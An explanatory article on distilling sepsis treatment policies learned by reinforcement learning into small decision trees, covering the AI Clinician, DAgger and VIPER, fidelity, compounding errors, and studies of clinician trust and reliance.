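# Evaluating distilled clinical decision policies with clinicians

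## What is a distilled clinical policy, and why would clinicians be given one?

A distilled clinical policy is a short set of treatment rules, usually a small decision tree, that researchers train to reproduce the recommendations of a larger, less readable AI model. Most work on these policies concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. It focuses on two decisions that intensive care clinicians make repeatedly for a septic patient: how much intravenous fluid to give, and how much vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that raises blood pressure.

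### One patient, two doses

Ruth Silva is the pseudonym that Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave to a real patient from the records of an American academic medical centre. She is 76 and on a ventilator, her sepsis is still undiagnosed, and her blood pressure is low. Her clinician has to settle both doses for the next four hours. The clinician who actually treated her gave more fluid and left the vasopressor alone. A computer model working from the same record recommended the opposite: leave the fluid, raise the vasopressor. (Sivaraman and colleagues picked her case because the model and past clinicians diverged there, so she says nothing about how often they do.)

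Guidelines do not settle how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis or when to start a vasopressor. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of crystalloid, a salt-based fluid, per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and a vasopressor if low blood pressure persists after the initial fluid. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low for that volume and very low for giving fluid before a vasopressor. If a patient's tissues still receive too little blood after that much fluid, the guidelines accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more.

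A policy is a rule that recommends a treatment for each state a patient can be in. "Fluid first, then vasopressor if the pressure stays low" is a crude example. The *state* summarizes the patient's condition at one moment, and the *action* is the treatment chosen for the next interval. Given Ruth Silva's current measurements, a policy assigns her to a state and returns the action listed for that state. It does this again four hours later with new measurements.

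Reinforcement learning is a family of computational methods for finding a good policy. The designer defines a *reward*, a number that scores outcomes, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A program can learn a board game by playing millions of games and losing most of them. Nobody can experiment on septic patients that way, so the sepsis programs learn from records of what clinicians did and what happened next.

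### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known policy of this kind, the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston teaching hospital. They extracted 48 variables per patient, including vital signs, laboratory values and treatments received, and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps.

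A clustering algorithm then sorted these four-hour snapshots into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group is one state, and the model treats all patients in it as interchangeable. Komorowski and colleagues divided the doses of each drug into five levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses clinicians had given, which makes 25 combinations, each of which is one action. The reward came only at the end of a patient's record and was plus 100 for survival or minus 100 for death.

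From the records they counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. With those frequencies an algorithm can compute a value Q(s, a), the expected future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. The finished policy picks the action with the highest value in every state:

π*(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a)

A discount factor of 0.99 per step shrinks later rewards slightly, so a late death weighs nearly as much as an early one.

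The 17,083 admissions provide little data for each pair of state and action. With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 pairs. The 80% of admissions used for training have at most 18 steps each, so they supply fewer than 250,000 snapshots, or an average of about 13 per pair, and these are spread unevenly. Komorowski and colleagues therefore discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which restricts the policy to treatments that clinicians had used reasonably often.

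On average, the resulting policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. In a second database covering many American hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time but would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. The advice for Ruth Silva fits that pattern. It came from a copy of the model that Sivaraman and colleagues retrained on newer records. Komorowski and colleagues also estimated that patients would do better under the policy than under their clinicians, but critics have disputed this.

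### Why a clinician cannot easily check the advice

The AI Clinician is a table with 750 rows, but printing it would not help much because each row stands for a region in a space of 48 measurements, and no list of thresholds defines the region's boundaries. The regions are also not clinical categories. The developers built 500 models from 500 different clusterings and kept the one that scored best, so a different choice would have grouped Ruth Silva with different patients.

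The value attached to each action is just as hard to inspect, because it summarises an expected chain of later states and treatments that nobody at the bedside can observe. A radiologist who doubts a program's reading of an X-ray can look at the film again, and for many diagnoses a later test shows who was right. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes sepsis dosing as having "no clear optimal solution, at least to the human eye". A patient may die after the best available dose or survive a poor one, so a single outcome gives the clinician almost no feedback on the advice.

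Developers have tried to explain the recommendation by displaying more information with it. Sivaraman and colleagues added a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's assignment to a state. One physician had assumed that the recommendation was based on central venous pressure, but he saw blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function) on the chart instead and could only guess where the recommendation came from. The chart could not fully explain the recommendation because it showed only how the system grouped patients, not how it chose a dose for each group.

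Newer sepsis models often replace the table with a neural network, which doesn't even have rows to print. In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles name this opacity as an obstacle to real-world use and propose distillation as the remedy. Of the acute-care clinicians surveyed in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI system generates its output increases their trust, while 47% agreed that such systems are reliable and accurate. These stated attitudes don't show what the same clinicians would do with a readable policy.

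### From teacher policy to decision tree

Distillation starts with a complex model that has already been trained, called the *teacher policy*. The developer runs it on a large number of patient states, records its recommendations, and fits a much simpler model, the *distilled policy*, to predict them. Because the distilled policy is trained to match the teacher's choices and not to improve patient survival, a good copy will also reproduce the teacher's errors. The *fidelity* of a distilled policy is the share of cases in which it makes the same recommendation as the teacher. Lan and colleagues report a fidelity of at least 0.998 for shallow decision trees for sepsis distilled from neural networks.

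A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a recommendation. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) formally defines a tree as a function that repeatedly splits the space of measurements until every region has one label. The three-question tree below is invented, does not come from a model, and is not medical advice.

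- Is the mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg? If no, change neither drug. If yes, go on.
- Has the patient already received 30 mL of fluid per kilogram? If no, give fluid and leave the vasopressor as it is. If yes, go on.
- Is the blood lactate above 4 mmol/L? If yes, raise the vasopressor and give a little more fluid. If no, raise the vasopressor only.

A clinician can apply this tree to Ruth Silva in a few seconds. They can also point to the specific line they disagree with, which they can't do with the 750-row table. Someone who thinks 30 mL per kilogram is too much for a patient with heart failure can object to that line, and a hospital committee could remove or change it before anyone used the tree.

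Decision trees are readable "when limited in size", according to *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but they grow fast. Three layers of questions allow at most 8 recommendations, while ten layers allow 1,024, which is more than the number of states in the AI Clinician. A small tree also may not be adequate. According to the ventilator triage paper, the best policy for a problem "may not have any interpretable structure", in which case a short tree has to leave something out.

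### Interpretability and explanation

Interpretability is how well a given user can follow, predict and check what a model does. One part of it is simulatability, the user's ability to work out what the model will recommend for a particular patient. An explanation is information shown with a recommendation about why it was made, and it does not necessarily make the model simulatable. For example, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician's decisions "clinically interpretable" because a separate analysis found that they depended mainly on sensible clinical variables. That explanation may be reassuring, but a doctor who has read it still cannot predict what dose the model will recommend for the next patient.

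A readable rule can be used only to explain another model's decisions. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) gives clinicians short rules that describe how a random forest, an ensemble of many trees, ranks people for a hypothetical intervention. The forest still makes the decisions. For one forest, the simplified model behind the rules accounted for about 79% of the variation in the forest's predictions (R² = 0.792), so a clinician who followed the rules would sometimes predict the wrong ranking. In a distilled policy in the strict sense, the tree itself issues the recommendation, and the path through it is the whole reason for the dose.

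A decision tree gives only part of the reason why a dose should be right. It can show that the recommendation followed from a lactate of 4.2 without justifying the threshold of 4.

### Readable, trusted, and deserving of trust

The rule "if a septic patient's blood pressure is low, give a starch solution" has only one condition, so anyone can apply it, but it is bad medicine. SCCM recommends against starches for resuscitation in sepsis and rates the certainty of that evidence as high. A tree distilled from the AI Clinician could match every one of its recommendations and still have no branch that specifies which fluid to give, because the AI Clinician's fluid dose pools crystalloids, blood products and colloids, the class that includes starches, into one volume.

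Trust raises a separate problem. It is the user's attitude, whereas trustworthiness consists of properties of the system, shown by evidence, that justify relying on it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, stresses that either can occur without the other. Nagendran and colleagues cite a case in which 50 general practitioners received incorrect AI advice on a skin problem and only 10% correctly disagreed with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting wrong recommendations.

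*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in a system as *warranted* if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. If a sepsis policy were replaced with a worse one without a clinician's knowledge, and the clinician's confidence stayed the same, that confidence must have rested on something else, perhaps the tidy layout or the name of the university. Distrust can be warranted in the same sense, and a developer should want users to distrust a system that cannot perform as promised. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, international experts agreed that only warranted trust in medical AI should be promoted.

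Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in an algorithm, because an algorithm makes no commitments and so cannot betray anyone. On Hatherley's view, discussed in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, it can be reliable but never trustworthy. The same article contrasts this with an account by Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while doing less to monitor whatever makes it reliable. This weaker notion is enough for clinical purposes, and it makes the stakes clear, since a doctor who trusts a dosing policy in this sense has stopped checking some of the doses. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A short tree might help by making the advice easy to check, but it might also look so sensible that clinicians don't bother to check it.

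Anyone arguing for giving clinicians a distilled policy has to answer three questions, and each answer needs its own evidence.

- Does the simple policy match the complex one? Fidelity measures this, and a fidelity of 0.998 is a strong answer to this question alone.
- Is its advice good? Agreement with recorded care, the share of past cases in which the policy recommends what the treating clinicians did, cannot settle that, because the clinicians may have been wrong. Researchers also use off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used to treat them.
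- Do clinicians decide better with the policy than without it? That takes an experiment with clinicians in it, since a sound and readable policy does nothing for Ruth Silva if her doctor ignores it when it is right or follows it when it is wrong.

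## How is a complex treatment policy turned into a simple one?

Distillation is mostly ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. The examples are patient states, and the labels are the actions the teacher policy recommends for them. Treatment complicates this because each dose affects the patient's state at the next decision. The best-known methods for handling this require running an unfinished policy and observing the results, which is unacceptable with patients.

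### Fitting a tree to the teacher

The developer can take the states from a hospital database, for instance every four-hour snapshot, and set some patients aside for testing. All of a patient's snapshots should go in either the training set or the test set, because consecutive snapshots are often almost identical and splitting them between the two would make the test too easy.

CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, then searches for the single question that best separates the teacher's recommendations. It tries every threshold on every measurement and scores each split by how mixed the recommendations are within the resulting groups. A common score is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of a group for which the teacher recommends action *k*. The impurity is zero when the whole group gets the same recommendation.

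Suppose the teacher recommends raising the vasopressor in 40 of 100 snapshots and leaving it unchanged in the other 60. The impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. A split at a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg puts 50 snapshots on each side, with 38 "raise" labels below the threshold and 2 above it. The average impurity falls to 0.22. If the developer stops there, the one-question tree has a fidelity of 86%, because it matches the teacher in 38 of the low-pressure snapshots and 48 of the others. If not, the algorithm repeats the search inside each group. It never revises an earlier question, so the finished tree may not be the best one of its size.

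The developer measures fidelity on the test patients and then prunes the tree by cutting branches that add little. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared several ways to do this. Merging two neighbouring leaves that recommend the same action makes the tree smaller without changing any recommendation. Capping the depth changes some recommendations, as does replacing a branch that almost always recommends the same action with a single leaf. Their own method runs the policy, counts how often each branch is used, and removes the least-used branches unless the reward drops too far. They check the reward because some rarely used branches are crucial. In intensive care, these could easily include a branch for a sudden collapse in blood pressure.

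### Mistakes that compound

A tree that matches the teacher in 99% of snapshots can still treat patients much worse than the teacher would. For example, if the tree withholds a vasopressor that the teacher would have given, four hours later the patient may be in a condition that rarely arises under the teacher's recommendations. The tree was trained on few examples of that condition, so it is more likely to be wrong again.

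*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a bound on how much worse a distilled tree can perform than its teacher. If the tree errs in at most a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, its extra loss over T steps can reach T²ε, where one unit is the largest possible loss in a single step. With the AI Clinician's 18 four-hour steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 18² × 0.01 = 3.24 units. If errors did not compound, it would be 18 × 0.01 = 0.18 units. The larger figure is a worst case, but fidelity alone cannot rule it out.

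Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm in 2011 to deal with this problem. The developer fits a first tree to states that the teacher visited, then puts the tree in control of the system and records the states it reaches. The teacher supplies the right action for each of these states. The developer adds the new examples to the old ones, fits another tree to all of them, and repeats the cycle. After several rounds, the training data cover the situations that the tree's own mistakes create.

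DAgger in its basic form counts every mismatch with the teacher equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this produces much larger trees than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the same cycle but gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected reward from state *s* under the teacher policy. The second term is the expected reward after taking the worst available action once and then following the teacher. The weight is therefore the largest drop in expected reward that a single mistake in that state can cause, according to the teacher's value estimates.

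An invented example with two states and two actions shows the effect. Its rewards use the AI Clinician's scale of -100 to +100.

| State | Snapshots | Q if vasopressor left alone | Q if vasopressor raised | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Collapsing | 10 | −60 | 40 | 100 |

A tree with only one leaf has to recommend the same action for everyone. "Leave the vasopressor alone" matches the teacher in 90 of the 100 snapshots, so a method that counts mismatches would choose it, but its 10 mismatches lose 100 points each, or 1,000 in total. "Raise the vasopressor" matches the teacher in only 10 snapshots, but its 90 mismatches lose 2 points each, or 180 in total, so it is the better tree here despite having 10% fidelity rather than 90%. VIPER draws a new sample of snapshots in proportion to their weights before fitting each tree. Collapsing patients then make up about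 85% of the training data, so the one-leaf tree recommends raising the dose.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a longer chain of decisions. They construct a case in which a policy that departs from the teacher in one state gets no reward, while another that departs from it almost everywhere gets nearly the full reward. The weighting also made trees much smaller on the video game Pong. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, counting both questions and leaves, while the smallest such DAgger tree had 7,967.

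VIPER's weights come from the teacher's Q-values, which are least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. This weakness matters more in medicine than in games. The formula takes the lowest Q-value in each state, which in hospital data may well belong to a treatment with almost no examples. The weighting also ignores the difference between a mild mistake and the worst possible one. Li and colleagues avoid this by scoring each possible recommendation by its own expected loss.

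Even a tree that plays perfectly in tests can contain a fault. For a simpler version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that got the maximum score on average over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then checked the tree formally and found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The neural network teacher did not fail from that position, so distillation had introduced the fault. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, a simpler fix than a neural network would allow, and a second formal check proved that the tree could no longer lose.

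### Hospital records show only what clinicians did

Both DAgger and VIPER depend on letting the tree act and then running the teacher on the states that follow. With hospital records, a developer can run the teacher on any recorded state but cannot find out which state would have come next if the tree had chosen the dose. The tree therefore learns only from states that past clinicians' decisions produced, and the policy might lead patients into different ones. For example, the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them, so under its policy many patients would presumably have reached later decisions with a different blood pressure and fluid balance.

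An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how badly a tree can perform if it never acts during training. They trained VIPER trees on Pong with and without letting the tree act, and limited the size of the trees to 80. The trees that had never acted had "equivalent model fidelity" but scored −7.6 on a scale from −21 to 21, while standard VIPER trees scored 21.0. Copying worked better in CartPole, where the policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart. There, 31-node trees that only copied the teacher's recorded behaviour scored 190 out of 200. It is unclear which of these tasks sepsis treatment resembles more closely. Sepsis developers also have a disadvantage that neither game presents, because the game trees learned from states their teacher had visited, while hospital records contain the states that clinicians' choices produced.

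The tree could act again on a simulated patient, and researchers have built simulations of sepsis, but the tree would then learn to treat simulated patients rather than real ones. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, uses a model of the patient to check a policy after training. The COOL-MC tool starts from a mathematical model of how patients move between states, follows a trained policy through it, and constructs only the states that the policy can reach, which makes the problem small enough for a verification program to handle. A developer could use the same approach to find where a distilled tree would take patients outside the range of the records. But if the model came from hospital records, its predictions would be least certain in those places.

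### A sepsis policy that stays close to clinicians

A developer can also reduce the mismatch by training a teacher that rarely departs from recorded care, because the states it leads to should then resemble those in the records. In 2025, Lan and colleagues trained such a teacher on MIMIC-III using deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate Q for every action from a patient's measurements. Their baseline network agreed with recorded care in 23.1% of cases. They then added behaviour cloning, here a penalty during training for departing from what the clinician did. Agreement rose to 90.6%, and they report that policy value did not fall.

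They distilled their networks into three kinds of shallow tree, which they call greedy, probabilistic and Q-regression. In the usual meaning of these terms, a greedy tree predicts the network's top-ranked action in each state, and a probabilistic tree predicts how likely the network is to choose each action. A Q-regression tree predicts the Q-values and recommends the action with the highest one.

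The fidelity of at least 0.998 reported by Lan and colleagues is more impressive if the teacher network's recommendations were varied. In one set of records of patients with low blood pressure, clinicians gave no treatment in 83% of hourly time steps, so a tree with a single leaf that always recommended "no treatment" would match them 83% of the time. The abstract by Lan and colleagues gives neither the share of each action nor the depth of the trees. If the network could choose among the usual 25 dose combinations, a tree with four layers of questions could recommend at most 16 of them, so it could reach a fidelity of 0.998 only if the network almost never recommended the other nine. The abstract also does not describe the test split or report any test with clinicians as users.

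If the 0.998 agreement between tree and network applies to the network that matched recorded care 90.6% of the time, and was measured on the same cases, the tree must have matched recorded care at least 90.4% of the time. Such a tree is close to a model of what clinicians already do, so one could try fitting a tree directly to their decisions, without the neural network.

### Simple policies without a teacher

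In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to predict which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses clinicians chose for patients with sepsis. They used up to 24 hours of data from each of 11,482 patients in MIMIC-III. Each leaf of the tree groups patients whom clinicians tended to treat similarly, and the policy recommends the most common treatment in that leaf. One variant lets the clinician choose among the two or three most common treatments. Another picks whichever of these had the best average outcome among patients in the leaf.

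The sepsis tree predicted clinicians' choices almost as well as a neural network that could use the patient's full history. The tree's AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones, was 86.9 and the network's was 88.1, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Matsson and colleagues also studied rheumatoid arthritis, where patients often stay on the same drug for many visits. They used separate trees for the first treatment, whether to switch later, and what to switch to. Together, these trees scored 94.9, compared with 91.8 for the network. Splitting the decision this way did not help in sepsis, where clinicians adjust doses continuously.

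A policy that stays close to recorded care is also easier to assess by off-policy evaluation, because more past patients received the treatment it recommends. On average, about 64 of some 2,300 test patients effectively contributed to the estimate for the sepsis tree, compared with 2 to 19 for four reinforcement learning policies.

Because this approach standardises common practice, it also standardises common mistakes. If most clinicians give a certain kind of patient too much fluid, the tree will recommend too much fluid. The variant that uses outcomes could in principle correct this, but its comparison of doses would be misleading if clinicians gave one dose to sicker patients and another to healthier ones for reasons that the records do not capture.

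*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) also learns trees from clinicians' actions, without a teacher or a reward, but its trees keep a numerical summary of the patient's history. At each time step, the tree takes in this summary and the new measurements, and returns a probability for each action, an updated summary, and a prediction of the next measurements. The tree's questions are soft, meaning that a patient goes down each branch with some probability. This lets the algorithm adjust the whole tree gradually, as in training a neural network. The algorithm starts with one question, tries splitting each leaf in turn, and keeps a split only if it improves predictions on validation data.

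Pace and colleagues used POETREE to predict antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive care patients. It reached an AUROC of 0.68 (on a scale of 0 to 1), against 0.67 for a neural network with memory. An ordinary tree without memory scored 0.50, no better than guessing. They also asked five practising UK clinicians to rate how well they could understand each model's decision process. The ordinary tree got 9.3 out of 10, POETREE 8.3 and the neural network 0.3. Five people are too few to settle much, but a small loss of readability seems acceptable given how much better POETREE predicted than the ordinary tree. However, each soft question in POETREE weighs all the measurements together, and Pace and colleagues make it readable by keeping only the measurement with the largest weight. The displayed tree can therefore differ from the model that made the prediction, which again raises the question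 of fidelity.

Both of these methods make a recommendation for every patient at every step. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead looked for situations where clinicians disagree. They extracted 15,653 intensive care stays with low blood pressure from MIMIC-III, and their training data contained 102,844 hourly time points with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg. A program learned which patients are similar for predicting treatment. It then picked out time points whose close neighbours had received different treatments and grouped them into 19 "decision regions". In each region, reinforcement learning chose between no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, and both. Everywhere else, the model assumes usual care.

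Zhang and colleagues had only nineteen recommendations to review, so they could check each one, and they found some that looked doubtful. Such problems would have been hard to find among the AI Clinician's 750 states. They had trained three versions of the policy with different rewards, and two of the three recommended no treatment in the two regions with the most severe hypotension. This is probably because many of these patients died whatever their clinicians did, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. In another region, the policy favoured giving both fluid and a vasopressor to patients who had recently received large doses of both and needed high levels of oxygen. Clinicians might hesitate to give such patients more fluid because it can enter the lungs.

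The framework does not recommend doses. Its regions are clusters, like the AI Clinician's states, so a doctor has to look at a region's average measurements to see what kind of patient belongs there. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients to try to learn why clinicians had departed from the policy, but the notes contained general plans, such as weaning the vasopressor as tolerated, and no reasons for specific choices.

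A simple policy can also be a formula. A sparse symbolic policy uses only a few measurements and operations, for example "change the vasopressor dose in proportion to how far the blood pressure is below 65" (again invented, and not medical advice). Genetic programming can find such formulas by repeatedly altering and recombining candidates and keeping the ones that perform best. Matsson and colleagues mention it among the direct routes to interpretable policies. A formula can vary a dose smoothly, while a decision tree usually has one fixed dose per leaf. Good formulas can be hard to find, though. Bastani and colleagues note that program-like policies from earlier work did worse than neural networks even on CartPole.

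### Distil, or learn the simple policy directly?

The main practical reason to use a teacher is that neural networks are easier to train than trees. Bastani and colleagues tested this on CartPole by comparing VIPER with a method that trains a tree policy directly by reinforcement learning. After 200,000 attempts at the task, the direct method scored 104.3 out of 200, while VIPER found a tree that scored the full 200 with a single question. A teacher can also make better decisions than the clinicians in the records, which is why researchers apply reinforcement learning to sepsis.

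One argument against distillation is that developers should not build a black box if they can avoid it. Matsson and colleagues side with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her concern that an explanation can misdescribe the black box does not apply to a policy distilled in the strict sense, because the tree has replaced the teacher. The rest of her argument still applies, because the developer fits the tree to imitate the teacher rather than to achieve the best patient outcomes possible with a policy of that size.

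Work on other control problems supports this objection. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), trees copied from a teacher perform poorly when no tree can approximate that teacher well, even though a tree following a strategy better suited to trees might have done better. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

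The case for distilling is weaker for sepsis than for games. The CartPole result concerns learning by trial and error, which is impossible with hospital records. Fitting a tree to clinicians' decisions is an ordinary prediction task, and Matsson and colleagues' tree came within 1.2 points of a neural network. The remaining reason to distill is that the teacher may choose better treatments than clinicians do. A teacher that agrees with clinicians in 90.6% of cases can improve on their decisions only in the other 9.4%, so a distilled tree is worth making only if it preserves the disagreements that help patients. A direct test would fit two trees of equal size to the same patients, one to the teacher's recommendations and one to the clinicians' decisions, and compare their estimated outcomes. Matsson and colleagues compared their trees with undistilled reinforcement learning policies, so their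 results do not show which of these two trees would do better.

### What a smaller tree costs

The clearest recent measurements of how performance varies with tree size come from simulated control tasks. Ringer and Tokic distilled neural networks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves, then used the trees to choose actions in the tasks. The table shows each tree's reward as a share of the reward earned by the network it was distilled from.

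| Task | Leaves | Share of teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | up to 1,024 | 100% |
| CartPole | up to 1,024 | 98% |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | 1,024 | 90% |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | 126 | 62% |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | 32 | 78% |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | up to 1,024 | 56% |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | up to 1,024 | 46% |

How much performance a policy loses when it is simplified depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic pruned the CartPole tree to six leaves without losing performance, but for the walking robot, even a tree far too large to read lost more than half of the reward. Bastani and colleagues had kept about 96% of the teacher's reward on a version of HalfCheetah, but with a tree of 9,757 nodes.

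Performance in the lunar lander task also did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. The tree with 32 leaves scored higher (206 ± 91) than the one with 126 (164 ± 150). Pruning can improve a policy by removing branches that fit the training data too closely, but the scores varied so much between landings that chance may explain some of the difference. Developers therefore have to test each candidate tree. Ringer and Tokic ran every pruned tree in the simulator, but a hospital developer has only past records to test on.

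In sepsis, the closest comparison is the 1.2-point gap in AUROC that Matsson and colleagues found between tree and network. AUROC here measures how well each model predicts clinicians' choices, so the gap may understate or overstate the harm to patients from using the tree. They considered trees with two to nine layers of questions and required every leaf to hold at least 1% of the training data, which allows at most 100 leaves. Most of the trees in the table are far larger, but a clinician may still find 100 leaves too many to read. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability, but suggest that a larger tree with familiar measurements could be easier to follow than a smaller one without them.

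## What do clinicians need from a simplified policy?

Size is only one of the things that make a policy usable at the bedside. Clinicians cannot use even a ten-leaf tree if its first question concerns a test result that arrives the next morning. Most research on what clinicians want from AI concerns tools that predict or diagnose, so applying its findings to a policy that recommends doses requires some inference.

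### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Their paper, *What Clinicians Want*, was one of the first studies to put this question to clinicians. Half of the participants were still in residency training. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included a hypothetical case. The intensive care clinicians were asked to imagine an alarm warning that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest they had not suspected.

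The clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which measurements had driven a prediction and to see that these fitted current medical evidence. They would accept errors if they could tell why the model had made them, for instance because it lacked part of the patient's history. Accuracy figures mattered when they first considered a tool, but whether they kept using it depended on how it performed with their own patients, which gave them "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". Many worried about alarm fatigue, and some suggested showing only predictions made with very high certainty.

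A decision tree can meet several of these requests. The path through it fits on one line of the patient's notes, such as "vasopressor raised because pressure still below 65 after 30 mL/kg of fluid". Tonekaboni and colleagues list decision trees and distillation among the routes to a transparent model. One senior intensive care clinician wanted to know the equation and its weights, but added that too much detail is "just not that helpful". The researchers warn that simplifying a model may amplify its errors for individual patients. They also question how far their findings apply to reinforcement learning, because they asked only about prediction.

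More recent interviews suggest that clinicians need practical guidance more than technical detail. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and clinical setting. In intensive care, a doctor deciding whether to give more fluid and a nurse adjusting a norepinephrine pump would presumably need different things from the same decision tree.

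The Dutch clinicians valued insights that were new to them and fitted the context, but it is hard to get these from a cautious policy. A tree that agrees with recorded care in 90% of cases will mostly recommend what the doctor was about to do. Designers could mark the leaves where the tree departs from usual practice, so that clinicians know where to look more closely. A senior emergency clinician in Toronto said that an unexplained discrepancy between a model and the current protocol would make the staff nervous, which is another reason to mark these leaves.

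Clinicians who already work with a sepsis tool may be less demanding. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 qualitative studies of diagnostic AI. In one of these, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at an American hospital that was using AI to diagnose sepsis. They were generally willing to trust it without fully understanding it, though some feared that over-reliance would erode their skills. In another study, 21 hospital leaders said that fit with the workflow and support from clinicians were the main ways to overcome obstacles to using such tools.

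### What raises clinicians' trust

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, estimated what changes clinicians' trust rather than asking them what they want, as interviews do. In the study, 275 Spanish healthcare professionals each evaluated 16 written scenarios that varied eight features of a clinical AI system and its use. A familiar interface had the largest effect on trust (0.71), followed by consensus in the team (0.64) and explainability (0.63). Stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10.

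The comparison depends on how widely the scenarios varied each feature. Raising a system's accuracy from 90% to 92%, for example, would give people little reason to trust it more. Ríos-Díaz also reports that five features describing how the system works and how people use it made up 80% of the total effect, while three features describing results made up 20%. If all eight features had equal effects, the first five would still make up 63%, so part of the imbalance comes from the number of features in each group.

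The study measured trust, not the quality of decisions, so it cannot show that explanations or team consensus help clinicians tell good advice from bad. If trust barely responds to accuracy, much of it is probably unwarranted. A developer could then get clinicians to trust a bad sepsis decision tree by copying the hospital's usual screen layout and having senior colleagues endorse it.

Clinicians give a different answer when researchers ask them directly. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as reasons to trust or distrust a system, but participants still consistently asked for explanations. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, a qualitative study, also describes accuracy and reliability as the core prerequisites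 for trust. These findings can all be true, because a doctor may sincerely rank accuracy first and still respond more to a familiar screen, and because an accuracy figure in a written scenario is much weaker evidence than a clinical validation study.

A familiar layout is worth having because it saves time and prevents mistakes, but the trust it produces is not evidence that the policy is good.

### From needs to design choices

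The invented tree from earlier, with its three questions about blood pressure, fluid already given and lactate, illustrates these needs. The numbers are not medical advice.

Every question in the tree should use a measurement that the clinician has at the moment of the decision. Blood pressure usually qualifies, but the latest lactate may be six hours old, so the tree needs a limit on how old a result can be. Hospital databases can hide this problem because a four-hour snapshot may average readings from before and after a dose change. A tree fitted to such snapshots will perform better in tests than it can at the bedside. In distillation, the teacher can use more measurements than the tree, so the developer can restrict the tree to what is available at the bedside and measure how much fidelity it loses.

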